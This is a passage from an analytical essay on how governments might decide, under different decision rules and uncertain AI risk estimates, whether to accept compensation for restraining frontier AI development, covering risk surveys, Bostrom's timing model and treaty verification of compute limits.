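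Under maximin, the neighbour would pay up to 3,000 unconditionally, because at that price its worst case is the same with or without a deal. Under minimax regret, it would pay up to 1,500. Its regret is c if it pays c and there was no catastrophe to prevent, and 3,000 − c if it refuses and the catastrophe happens, and the two are equal when c is 1,500. With equal probabilities, it would pay at most 750.

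Two governments with the same rule may therefore fail to agree. If both use equal probabilities, the neighbour offers at most 750 and the country wants at least 1,042.5. If both use minimax regret, the figures are 1,500 and 2,000. But a neighbour using maximin and a country using minimax regret can settle on any amount between 2,000 and 3,000.

They can do better still if the neighbour promises to pay 4,000 in a transformation and nothing otherwise, which is enough under minimax regret. The neighbour would keep 6,000 in a transformation, and its worst payoff in any state would be 0, so the promise leaves it no worse off under maximin. Both sides gain because they care about different states. But the neighbour may wish it had not made the promise once payment is due, so the country would be wise to ask for shares or a deposit at the start.

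When the country holding back is itself the leader in AI, the payment may have to come from a state that is behind. Aarne and Petrie model this choice by expected utility. They set the value of a stable agreement at 1, and the value of losing a race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. A state prefers to race if

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance of winning) > 1.

Suppose a leader has an 80% chance of winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5, which Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable, the left side is 1.08, so the laggard's concessions need to make the agreement only 8% more valuable to the leader. They suggest that states which value territory and resources in proportion to their amount might value winning at 2 to 10. At 10, the agreement would have to become 7.2 times as valuable.

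Money cannot always compensate the leader in AI for accepting a deal, because part of what it gives up is its lead. A transfer of money can leave both sides better off than no deal, but one side can gain relative power only if the other loses it. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) presents a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most attractive to China are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

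### Why a government may profess a costlier rule

Outsiders cannot observe a government's decision rule directly, so the government has a reason to misstate it. Suppose the country really is satisficing and would accept 250, and the neighbour would pay up to 1,500. If they split the difference, the country receives 875. If it claims to use equal probabilities, its minimum appears to be 1,042.5 and the same split gives it about 1,271. If it claims to use minimax regret, it asks for at least 2,000 and gets no deal.

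The bluff is risky if the country doesn't know the neighbour's rule either. If the neighbour's limit is 750, an honest country receives 500, while one that claims to need 1,042.5 and cannot back down receives nothing. If the limit is either 750 or 1,500, bluffing does better on average only when the chance of 1,500 exceeds about 56%. The neighbour can bluff too. If it would pay up to 3,000 but claims a limit of 750, and the country claims to need 1,042.5, they miss a deal that both would have accepted at any price from 250 to 3,000.

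A country can also bargain for more compensation by making development look more feasible. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could produce frontier models and needs to do so to protect its members' sovereignty. If that is right, even countries that could not build such models alone have something to give up and can ask for compensation. A credible plan strengthens their bargaining position even if they would rather not carry it out.

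A payer can test whether a government follows the rule it claims to use by offering it a choice of two contracts. The first guarantees 50 in every state and 250 after a breakout. The second pays 4,000 in a transformation and nothing otherwise. A satisficing government will accept only the first, because the second could leave it with nothing or worse. A government using minimax regret will accept only the second, because under the first it could still miss almost all of a transformation. A satisficing government that claims to use minimax regret because that rule requires more compensation would therefore get a contract it doesn't want.

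The test fails if the government can sell the contract. Investors who put the chance of a transformation at 10% might pay up to 400 for a claim to 4,000 if it happens. With that cash, a satisficing government could meet its standard in every state and have 150 left over. To prevent this, the payer would have to forbid resale or compensate the government with something only it can use, such as access to AI systems.

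## Whether usable probabilities and bounds exist for AI outcomes

A government that maximises expected utility needs a probability for every column of the payoff table. Errors in these probabilities matter most for catastrophe and transformation, which have by far the largest losses and gains. Defenders of the rule think experts, forecasters and historical precedent can supply figures good enough to use. Critics regard such figures as guesses, and a government that agreed with the critics would have to use a rule that needs no probabilities. The two sides also disagree about the tails, where an analyst needs either evidence of how quickly outcomes become less likely as they become more extreme, or a limit on how extreme they can be.

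### The case against the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask how a forecaster could justify an estimate of extinction risk to a sceptic. Insurers can price a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers have never seen a giant asteroid hit, but they can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, which is far more reliable than any theory of technology and politics.

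That leaves personal judgement. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's track record is almost no guide to how well they estimate the probability of rare events. If one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. Telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another.

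Assigning zero probability to an event is an easy mistake to detect if the event happens, and logarithmic scoring gives it an infinite penalty. Forecasters therefore have a reason to report the higher end of their range when they are unsure how small a risk is.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the essay replied that this last claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of it, since nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise a risk that nobody can estimate. The argument about freedom also applies to a government that develops frontier AI, because it exposes citizens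 to a danger that many of them reasonably refuse to accept.

Defenders of forecasting answer that other people can at least check a stated probability. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that forecasts show who has been right about AI progress and that they complement scenario planning. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, points out that even events that look unique belong to broader classes. A Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but forecasters could compare it with other withdrawals from international agreements.

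Officials can use precedent to assess some columns of the payoff table. They can study how earlier technologies raised output and how often states have overtaken their rivals in an arms race, but they have much less precedent for a catastrophe or a transformation.

### What surveys and tournaments have found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there’s a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at about 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question. These opinions can change quickly. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, reports that the expected date of human-level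 performance moved one to five decades earlier in fourteen months.

Narayanan and Kapoor repeat the common criticism that the people who answer such surveys may differ from those who don't. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust its method is. A harder problem is that even in a perfect sample, thousands of respondents can share the same bias and lack the same evidence.

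Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is relevant to a government considering restraint, but it doesn't supply a probability, because researchers who put the risk at 2% and at 50% could both want a slowdown.

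The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the best exercise of its kind, report these estimates from the tournament of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
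|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. The differences between their estimates are large enough to affect policy. Jones's planner, with a risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10%, adopts AI if the extinction risk is below 4.9%. This planner would adopt AI based on the median AI expert's estimate but not the upper-quartile one, and would adopt it based on at least three-quarters of the superforecasters' estimates.

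*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports a wider gap, with a group of sceptics putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of concerned experts putting it at 25%. Under Jones's utility function, with a risk aversion of 2 and an infinite gain from AI, compensating a country for holding back would require raising its consumption to about 143 times today's level if the sceptics were right, whereas the country should hold back without compensation if the concerned experts were right.

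Averaging the two figures gives different answers depending on the type of average. Their ordinary average is about 12.6%, at which a 14% rise in consumption is enough. Their geometric mean, which forecasters often use when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, is about 1.6%, at which a ninefold rise is needed. Expected utility requires the ordinary average if officials think each group is equally likely to be right. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates reaches a best estimate of 1.6% by a different method and warns that "means are misleading" when the inputs are so uncertain. An official who maximises expected utility can't act on that warning, because the rule uses only the mean.

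### How well people have predicted AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are much easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of progress forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

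Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher figure than most forecasts. AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

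Some forecasts were accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise anyone who insists on using estimates of extinction risk to prefer the superforecasters' figures, because forecasting experts usually beat specialists. Todd's results weaken this part of their case, because specialists predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did. That is some reason to take the specialists' higher estimates of extinction risk more seriously, but predicting test scores is a different skill from predicting whether people will lose control of a powerful system.

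The record is better evidence about when very capable AI will arrive than about what will happen afterwards. Faster progress makes both a transformation and a catastrophe more likely in the near future. Suppose officials double their estimates of both, leaving the other two columns aside. If they began with 5% for transformation and 10% for catastrophe, the average advantage of development rises from 150 to 300. If they began with 2% and 20%, the average advantage of restraint rises from 100 to 200. Learning that AI is advancing faster than expected could therefore widen the disagreement between two governments. It would favour restraint in both cases only if speed made catastrophe more likely relative to transformation, for example by leaving less time for safety research.

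A government also needs conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if it developed AI and what would happen if it held back. Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasting systems now match the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that such systems did much worse on conditional questions, and experts think they still trail the best human forecasters on these. Even a good conditional forecast may not identify causes. A country might restrain AI because it had already seen signs of danger, so a high rate of disasters among countries that restrained AI would not show that restraint caused them.

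### Measuring how fat a tail is

Even with good probabilities for the four columns, an analyst would not know how far the extremes extend. Climate economists have tried to measure this for Weitzman's dismal theorem. The tail index is the exponent k from the earlier rule for power-law tails, and the mean is infinite when k is 1 or lower. An analyst can't detect an infinite mean by averaging data, because the average of any finite set of numbers is finite.

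Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, estimated the index instead. They ran three climate-economy models 100,000 times each, with different values for the uncertain inputs, and recorded the social cost of carbon, which is the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They then looked only at the largest results. If x₀ is the smallest result that counts as part of the tail, a standard estimate is

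1/k = the average of ln(x/x₀) over the results above x₀.

A tail whose results lie far above x₀ has a large average and therefore a low index. Anthoff and Tol repeated the calculation for different definitions of the tail, from the ten largest results to the largest 10%, and compared several estimators. The figures below come from one of these, with a risk aversion of 1 and a 1% annual discount on future welfare.

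| Source of the estimates | Tail index | Is the mean finite? |
|---|---:|---|
| DICE model | 9.0 | Yes |
| PAGE model | 3.5 | Yes |
| FUND model | 0.6 | No |
| 2,786 published estimates | 1.2 | Probably, but the data do not rule out an infinite mean |

The result for FUND depends on the discount rate on future welfare. Raising that rate to 3% raises FUND's index to about 3.5. The published version, *Testing the dismal theorem* (2022), concludes that the collected estimates give the theorem "qualified support".

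The test is useful for checking a model, but it measures the model's tail, not the climate's. PAGE has a thin tail partly because its designers gave each uncertain input a minimum and maximum value. FUND and DICE differ partly because FUND subtracts climate damage from income, so damage can use up all of it, while DICE reduces income by a proportion.

Nobody could run a comparable test for AI today. No established family of models estimates the range of gains and losses from a country's AI policy, and surveys collect probabilities of disaster but not estimates of how large disasters of different probabilities would be. Past accidents don't provide these estimates either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, too few for a good trend line, and that any trend would describe current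 systems instead of the future ones that people fear. A government facing fat tails on both sides would also need an index for the gains, which the climate studies did not have to estimate.

### Limits on gains and losses

Without data on the tails, an analyst might still be able to put limits on them. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses. An economy whose energy use grew by 30% a year would need all of that energy in less than 120 years. It might keep growing by getting more value from each unit of energy, but probably not forever. The economic limits from Jones's weak links would bind much sooner.

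These arguments make an infinite gain hard to believe, but they don't establish which finite limit a government should use. With the earlier density 1/(2x²), losses limited to 1,000 and restraint worth 0, the average payoff from development depends on the limit on gains. An economist impressed by weak links might limit gains to 500, which makes the average −0.35, so restraint needs no payment. A physicist who thought only of energy might allow gains of up to 5 billion, which makes the average +7.7. Under minimax regret, the payment is also zero with the first limit, but about 2.5 billion with the second. The choice of limit hardly matters only if utility levels off well before the economy reaches the limit.

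Extinction looks like a natural limit on losses, since a country can't lose more than all its people and everything they own. Some people would dispute this because they think permanent tyranny or suffering would be worse. Those who accept the limit still have to decide how large a loss extinction would be. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people consider extinction unfathomably bad because it would prevent all future lives, while others count only the people alive today.

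Sufficient compensation can depend on how much weight officials give people who have not been born, a moral disagreement that evidence about AI cannot settle. Under equal probabilities, sufficient compensation is 1,042.5 if the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, and zero if the loss is 5,170 or more.

### Ranges and breakeven analysis

Officials who distrust exact probabilities may still be willing to give ranges. With the ranges used earlier to illustrate maxmin expected utility, the payment that makes restraint as good as development on average runs from 78 to about 1,009. An offer above 1,009 is enough on every forecast in those ranges, and one below 78 is enough on none. For offers between those figures, the answer depends on the forecast, so the government needs better estimates or another rule.

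Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis when the ranges of costs and benefits are enough to settle a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it even if nobody can say which figure is most likely. It should not ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings between $600 million and $500 billion in benefits. The method fails when the ranges overlap. Sunstein's example is a technology that could cost anything from zero to $900 billion, or even cause human extinction, and whose benefits could also be anything from zero to $900 billion or more. Frontier AI looks much more like this example than the first two.

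Officials can still use the method to narrow their disagreement. In the payoff table, development has the higher average unless a catastrophe is more than five times as likely as a transformation. Suppose a payer offers 500, and officials put the chance of a catastrophe and of a breakout at 10% each. They should accept if they think the chance of a transformation is below about 11%. Officials who can't agree on an exact figure might still agree on whether it is above or below 11%.

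Lohn wants officials to ask for more than a probability. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence supports a one-in-six chance of rolling a star, which Lohn calls the "belief" in a star. The chance could be as high as four in six, which is its "plausibility". The gap between the two comes from ignorance about the unseen sides. Similarly, two experts might both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%, one with strong evidence for and against it and the other with almost none. The second expert might have a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%.

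This helps a government choose a rule as well as a forecast. Officials could use the first expert's figure directly in an expected utility calculation. If they treated the second expert's two figures as the ends of a range, maxmin expected utility would give nearly the same answer as maximin. But Lohn warns that belief and plausibility do not always work as limits on a probability, especially when experts contradict one another.

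### Asking insurers to price imagined catastrophes

Ranges are of little use for disasters that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, regard this as the main obstacle to analysing AI risk. They propose that one group of people invent catastrophes in detail and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability of each scenario and the losses it would cause. Decision makers would then combine the results, and the groups would repeat the process as their understanding improved.

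The idea has a precedent in the US government's terrorism insurance programme. In one exercise, the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind blowing in a specified direction. Carpenter and colleagues think this level of detail would help underwriters judge AI scenarios. It might also reduce exaggerated fears, since a vague disaster can seem likely until someone has to describe each step. They want one group to invent the disasters and another, working independently, to decide how likely they are.

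In the model, total losses are the sum of the losses from each catastrophe in a period. If catastrophes occur at an average rate of r a year and cost Z on average, the expected annual loss is r × Z. But if the losses from a single catastrophe have a tail index of 1 or lower, Z is infinite, and so is the expected annual loss, however rare catastrophes are. The model therefore does not avoid the problem of fat tails.

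The terrorism exercise is also a better precedent for estimating losses than probabilities, because insurers had to assume that the bomb had gone off. Insurers normally have a strong reason to be accurate, since they lose money if they set a price too low. That reason disappears for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. The scheme covers only harms, so a government would need a separate process for imagining and pricing beneficial transformations. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove deep ambiguity. It seems most useful for large but survivable disasters, where it could improve the estimates for part of the catastrophe column.

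In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that risk management requires knowledge of outcomes that nobody has. She would rely more on arrangements, including insurance, that compensate people after harm occurs. That could work for many failures of AI products, but not for a catastrophe that a country does not survive.

### What would settle the dispute

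Narayanan and Kapoor say that the present estimates lack support, but they do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, so better evidence could change their minds. Going by the asteroid example, that evidence might be a long record of small AI accidents, graded by severity, together with a tested theory of how small accidents become large ones. Without the theory, the record would be little help in estimating the risk of catastrophes, which might have different causes.

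Researchers could test conditional forecasts sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. If forecasters cannot predict the effects of a decision in the game, officials have little reason to trust their predictions about an AI treaty. Success would be weaker evidence, since the real world is far more complicated.

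Carpenter's scheme suggests another test, in which several teams of underwriters would price the same scenarios independently. If their prices differed as much as the figures of the sceptics and the concerned experts, they would mostly reflect who was on each team. If the prices differed by a factor of two or three, a government could reasonably use them as a range.

A government can decide even if supporters and critics of the estimates don't agree on an exact probability. In the example with an offer of 500, evidence that the chance of a transformation is clearly above or below 11% would be enough. Evidence about probabilities can't settle how bad extinction is, so a government whose choice depends on that will have to defend its answer on moral grounds.

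## Whether restraint has a worst case of its own

The zeros in the RESTRAIN row treat holding back as safe. If those payoffs are wrong, they would mislead even a government with perfect probabilities. Critics argue that another country may cause the catastrophe anyway, that people die while the world waits for better medicine, and that a rival may cheat. Cautious rules favour restraint only if it is the safer option, so any of these objections could change the rules' results.

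### A catastrophe that starts abroad

If another country's AI would destroy this country whether or not it built AI too, RESTRAIN also yields −1,000 in the catastrophe column. A transfer of c is worthless there because no one survives to use it.

| Option | Catastrophe | Modest gains | Transformation | Rival breaks out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DEVELOP | −1,000 | 20 | 5,000 | −50 |
| RESTRAIN, with a transfer of c | −1,000 | c | c | c − 200 |

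Without payment, DEVELOP now weakly dominates RESTRAIN, since it does equally well in a catastrophe and better in the other three states.

Under maximin, the options tie at −1,000 however much the payer offers. The government could break the tie by comparing the next-worst state, which is a breakout for both options. It would then develop unless it received 150 after a breakout, as it did when officials ruled out a catastrophe.

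Minimax regret now requires 2,510, up from 2,000. This is also the figure with the catastrophe ruled out, because a government that develops AI has no regret over a disaster that restraint would not have prevented.

With equal probabilities, the price rises from 1,042.5 to about 1,723. Under Hurwicz's criterion, equal worst cases cancel out, so the price depends only on the best cases and is 5,000 as long as the weight on the worst case is below 1. A satisficing government that wants at least 50 in every state cannot accept any offer.

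Clarke (2015), in *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, raised an even stronger objection to worst-case reasoning. In his model, cutting emissions costs C and severe climate change costs L. The cuts may prevent the damage, prove unnecessary, or fail. If they fail, a government that made them loses C + L, while one that did nothing loses only L. Cutting emissions therefore has the worse worst case, so maximin rejects it if there is any chance that the cuts will fail.

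Clarke then lets China and the United States choose separately, when their policies may or may not work. Again, neither country cuts emissions under maximin if the cuts might fail. If the cuts are certain to work, China should act when the damage from nobody acting exceeds its own costs plus the damage that American inaction would still cause.

The reworked payoff table produces a tie instead of a rejection only because restraint costs nothing in a catastrophe. If the country had spent even 1 unit on inspections, maximin would favour development, and no transfer could change that.

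Minimax regret works better when action might fail. A government that acts in vain regrets the cost of acting, C, and one that fails to prevent avoidable damage, L, regrets L − C, so Clarke recommends acting when L is more than twice C. He applies the same threshold to each country in the two-country version, where it seems too low. If the United States does nothing, China's cuts would prevent only part of the damage, so China would have less to regret if it didn't make them. On the usual definition of regret, China's cuts are justified only if the damage they would prevent is more than twice their cost.

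The main reply to this objection is that a country can rarely be sure its own choice makes no difference. The government could keep the original catastrophe column for disasters that only its own systems would cause, and add a second for disasters that would come from abroad anyway. Minimax regret again requires 2,000. The two options still tie under maximin, but the next-worst payoff is now −1,000 for DEVELOP and −200 for RESTRAIN, so a government that breaks ties by comparing next-worst payoffs restrains without payment. Under expected utility, only the risk that restraint removes counts. If the total risk is 10% and restraint lowers it to 9%, restraint avoids an expected loss of 10 units, not 100.

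How much risk a country can remove by holding back depends on who else does the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated in late 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. The objection is therefore strong against a country that stops alone but much weaker against a treaty that takes effect only when every leading developer has joined.

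### The cost of waiting

Sunstein worried that precaution could forfeit miracles. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that the status quo is deadly too. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom, a philosopher long known for his warnings about AI, therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe.

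In his simplest model, the world launches superintelligence now or never. Without it, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x must be below about 97%.

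If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Lower mortality also raised the acceptable risk in Jones's model.

Bostrom next considers delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer. He assumes that people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year and that the risk of the launch killing everyone falls by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than roughly the share of people who would die during the year. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months when it starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the world should launch at once even when the risk starts at 50%.

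More elaborate versions assume that safety research speeds up once developers can study the actual system. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

These results depend heavily on how much people value very long lives. If people discount future years at 3% a year, Bostrom's assumptions imply that the risk limit for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%. The model's constant death rate also overstates the harm of short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of the model's rate, because most people die old. A rate of 1%, which allows for some ageing among people now alive, lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eight and a half years.

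Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not necessarily endorse counting only present people as an overall moral view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one.

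A critic in that discussion objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments in practice spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. The critic agreed that governments care less about future people but denied that they are indifferent to extinction.

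Haggstrom makes a different complaint in *Full speed ahead!*, that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. If most people would refuse, a government that followed Bostrom's calculation would override the preferences of the people it was trying to save.

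Maximin still favors holding back under Bostrom's argument, because the worst result of holding back is 40 more years of life on average and the worst result of launching is none. Minimax regret, however, favors launching, because the regret is 40 years for a failed launch and 1,360 years for a missed success. The earlier compensation formula gives (1,360 − 40)/2, or 660 extra years of life per person, which no one could provide.

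A satisficing government might decide that about 70 years of life is enough. Bostrom agrees that this view would justify much longer delays, but he rejects it. He thinks people find extra years less attractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

A payer could also offer medicine instead of money. Bostrom suggests that if other advances were going to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. The draft treaty would allow specialised AI for drug discovery and medical diagnosis, so a country that held back could still get some of AI's medical benefits.

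In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, argued for delay in *AI 2040*. In its scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the group wants time to deal with loss of control, mass unemployment and concentrated power. Companies in several countries would scale up slowly under a verified agreement. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, add that it aims to keep the whole process reversible.

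The group does not propose economic stagnation. A footnote in the scenario has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers". So the group differs less from Bostrom than it first appears. In his model, a ten-year delay is close to optimal if the initial risk is about 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

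Such a delay is also much cheaper to buy than permanent restraint. Suppose holding back postpones the transformation by ten years and the government discounts the gains at 3% a year. Its 5,000 is then worth about 3,720, so it gives up only 1,280. Minimax regret requires (1,280 − 1,000)/2, or 140 units, instead of 2,000. This assumes that the country eventually receives its full share and that the extra decade prevents the catastrophe. If the delay only postpones the catastrophe, the country gains little.

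### Cheating, breakout and the right to leave

The draft treaty is designed to make cheating difficult by controlling computer chips. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, slightly less than many near-frontier models needed in 2025, and require approval for those above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 top AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would trace existing chips, and inspectors would check how owners used them.

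These limits would soon become too loose if research continued freely. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year, so after five years someone evading the limits would need only about 1/240 as much. Scher and his colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more efficient, although they acknowledge that such bans are normally a bad idea.

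An agreement that let countries keep their existing chips would preserve today's uses of AI but also allow a country to break out quickly. If the signatories dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. This would give the others more time to respond, but everyone would lose many uses of AI that are already safe.

Secret programmes are harder to rule out. The AI Futures Project's scenario considers a covert project with the equivalent of about 500,000 top chips, out of about 200 million worldwide, which would progress slowly because it had so little computing power. But Friedman points out that the plan aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power even though, by its own assessment, many of the necessary verification systems do not exist. Even if the plan met that target, the remaining 1% would be equivalent to about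 2 million chips, enough for four such projects. Time may also be short, since the AI Futures Project announced in November 2026 that it expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027.

If a rival breaks out, the country's loss depends partly on how quickly it can leave the agreement and rebuild. Finke would set the initial term at five years. If the parties could not agree by then on conditions for relaxing the limits, they could extend the term by two years or end the agreement. He proposes four months' notice for withdrawal. The New START nuclear treaty required three months, the Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, because countries have used such clauses in controversial ways, as the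 United States did when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

A simple example shows how warning and notice affect the losses from restraint. Suppose the country needs 12 months to build a frontier programme, which Finke gives as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre. It gives four months' notice as soon as it learns of the rival's plans, and it cannot start building until the notice expires. It loses 50 units if a breakout occurs, plus 12.5 for every month that it then goes without frontier systems. A satisficing government wants at least 50 units in every state it considers, and those states do not include a catastrophe abroad.

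| Months of warning before the breakout | Months without frontier systems | Loss from the breakout | Sufficient compensation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 16 | 250 | 300 |
| 4 | 12 | 200 | 250 |
| 8 | 8 | 150 | 200 |
| 12 | 4 | 100 | 150 |
| 16 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The loss of 200 in the original payoff table assumes four months of warning. Each further month of warning saves the payer 12.5, which could cover part of the cost of better inspections. A one-year notice period would add 100 to the price. Shortening the notice period helps only against outsiders and secret cheats. If another signatory leaves openly, the country is warned when that signatory gives notice, so shortening the period for everyone cuts the warning as much as the wait and saves no time.

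Strict enforcement could create a worst case of its own. Bostrom warns that policing a pause might push the world towards totalitarianism, or that a temporary ban might become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, causing a dangerous jump in capabilities when it ended. The draft treaty's research ban addresses the risk of a jump but increases the risk of totalitarianism, because states would have to monitor researchers as well as chips. Scher and his colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

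Their treaty would also let members go beyond sanctions to disrupt a dangerous project, which could start a war. Friedman adds that verification cannot give a state a reason to stay in an agreement after a change in technology, leaders or the balance of power.

### What would reverse each rule's verdict

The table below starts from the original payoffs, without compensation.

| Rule | Choice without payment | What would reverse it |
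|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Restrain | A breakout or a war over enforcement would cost a country that held back more than 1,000 |
| Minimax regret | Develop | The country would still gain at least 4,000 from a delayed transformation |
| Equal probabilities | Develop | The country would still gain at least 4,170 from a delayed transformation |
| Hurwicz's criterion (equal weights) | Develop | The country would still gain at least 4,200 from a delayed transformation |

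The last three reversals also require an agreement that stops other countries from causing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would happen anyway, development still weakly dominates restraint unless the delayed gains or other benefits make restraint better in at least one state of the world. A government using maximin would be indifferent if the catastrophe were equally bad either way, but would develop if the agreement made the catastrophe even slightly worse for it.

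A satisficing government required a transfer of 250 to accept restraint, and a government using robust decision making required 370. If a foreign catastrophe is possible, a satisficing government that insists on at least 50 in every state must refuse every offer. Under robust decision making, the required transfer depends on how often such a catastrophe occurs in the simulated futures. If enforcement fails to prevent a catastrophe in 5% of futures, the transfer needed for success in 90% of futures rises from 370 to about 408. If enforcement fails in more than 10%, no transfer is enough.

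## Which of these rules governments already follow

Governments rarely name the decision rule they use, so outsiders have to infer it from appraisal manuals, safety laws, security doctrine and treaties. Departments within the same government often use different rules.

### Appraising regulations in the United States

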